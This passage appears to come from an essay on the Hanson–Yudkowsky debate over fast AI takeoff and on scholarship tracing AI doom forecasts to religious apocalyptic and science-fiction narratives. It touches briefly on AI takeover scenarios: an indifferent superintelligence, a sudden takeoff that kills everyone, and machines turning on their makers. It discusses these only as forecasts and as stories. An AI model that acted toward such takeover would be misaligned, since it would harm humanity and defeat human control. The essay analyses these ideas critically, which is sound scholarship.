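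I think both of these points stand, in the sense that they don't conflict.

Hanson's argument is a reason to be less sure of every dramatic part of the forecast, and Yudkowsky's is a reason not to treat the peaceful alternative as the default. The bias Hanson describes should affect his own forecast too, since he took an abstract trend from the past two million years and extended it into a future he couldn't see.

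On 9 December Hanson posted "The Bad Guy Bias", about research showing that people care more about harm someone inflicts than harm from nature or neglect. He expected this bias to make people worry too much about "evil alien intent" and too little about accidents. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when he wanted them to see how well-meaning projects go wrong by default. The bias is a reason to doubt fears of a robot rebellion, but if anything it suggests that people underrate the danger from an indifferent machine.

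Later that day Hanson retold Yudkowsky's view as scripture. "In the Beginning" a blind creator, evolution, made a race that could see and love. A few geniuses among them would build an AI that would remake the world more thoroughly than the Flood and reign forever as "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky said that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". Two days later he listed his actual positions and insisted that the story wasn't about good versus evil, though the list refers repeatedly to "the good guys".

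Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 15 December. He supposed that Hanson emphasized the drama because Hanson thought it was a main source of bias. But Yudkowsky said that in the story he told himself, the drama came from handling forces so extreme that every idea he had would be wrong. He saw himself as the enemy, and said he would disdain "anything so cliched as Armageddon". This is a better story than Armageddon, but it still has a hero and the world at stake, so it hardly answers Hanson's charge.

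Yudkowsky then asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. Hanson compared the situation to a dozen people standing around Tolkien's ring of power, and admitted that he would grab it if he thought he would use it better than whoever else was about to grab it. But he called this a very dramatic story, whose likelihood "we are therefore biased to overestimate". He was glad that somebody was working on the problem, but objected that if too many people overrated the scenario, it would draw attention away from other scenarios.

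Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to underrate disasters that would make dull stories, and Yudkowsky quoted him on how rarely films show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. The forecast's ending, a takeoff in which everyone dies before noticing anything, gives the heroes nothing to do, unlike a war against robots. Hanson's bias makes the race between the teams and the lone genius seem more likely, while Bostrom's probably makes the abrupt ending seem less likely than it is, though nobody has measured either effect for this forecast.

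### Apocalypses, old hopes and old fears

Scholars of religion and literature have found the same patterns over a much longer period. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) named three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: a feeling of not belonging in the world, a longing for a new heavenly one, and the belief that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) applies his reading to more recent writers, who dream of technology repairing a broken world and freeing the mind from its body.

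The pattern fits Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to moving human minds into machines, better than it fits the six claims about takeoff. None of the six mentions a new body or a better world. The claims often appeared alongside hopes for these things, but Hanson, who was skeptical of FOOM, shared those hopes. He and Yudkowsky both recommended freezing people at death in case later medicine could revive them. Hanson also expected people to live on as computer emulations, which is about as close to a purified body as technology is likely to come, so he fits Geraci's third feature better than Yudkowsky does. Two men are a small sample, but if such hopes were enough to make someone believe in FOOM, Hanson should have believed in it.

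Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to a millenarian project because machines equal to people always seem to lie in the future. The Singularity Institute's early predictions support the comparison, since the dates it gave for such a machine passed without one. The comparison has since become harder to make, because AI has done many things that people once expected only from a machine equal to them.

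Dihal and her colleague Stephen Cave worked from literature. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, they surveyed 300 works and sorted what they found into four pairs:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfill every desire | People no longer needing each other |
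| Power over others | Machines turning on their makers |

Whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true depends on control. Good's forecasts of a world without work and a "redundant" human race fit the second row almost word for word. But the survey mixed fiction with nonfiction, so it can show that the same hopes and fears recur, but not who borrowed them from whom.

Some critics also argue that the pattern distorts judgment. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and suggests that unnoticed religious narratives have led the philosopher Toby Ord to exaggerate the danger of AI relative to climate change. According to Grba, science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts.

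The strongest reply is that true warnings can follow the apocalyptic pattern as well as false ones. Climate scientists also describe a coming catastrophe, human guilt and a need to change before it is too late, and they have measurements to support it. People therefore have to examine the evidence for each claim separately. This reply works only for claims that have evidence or an argument behind them. When a date or timescale goes beyond the argument given for it, the old pattern may well be the better explanation of where it came from.

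Stories may also resemble each other because they describe the same real difficulty. In a lecture on why imagined machines rebel, Dihal argues that the qualities a machine would need to fulfill people's hopes would also let it choose not to. Her argument explains a great deal of fiction, but it also fairly describes an engineering problem, and it doesn't depend on anyone having read the fiction. Machines and stories have long influenced each other. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) mentions Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend. The Greeks who told such stories were already skilled at building mechanical devices.
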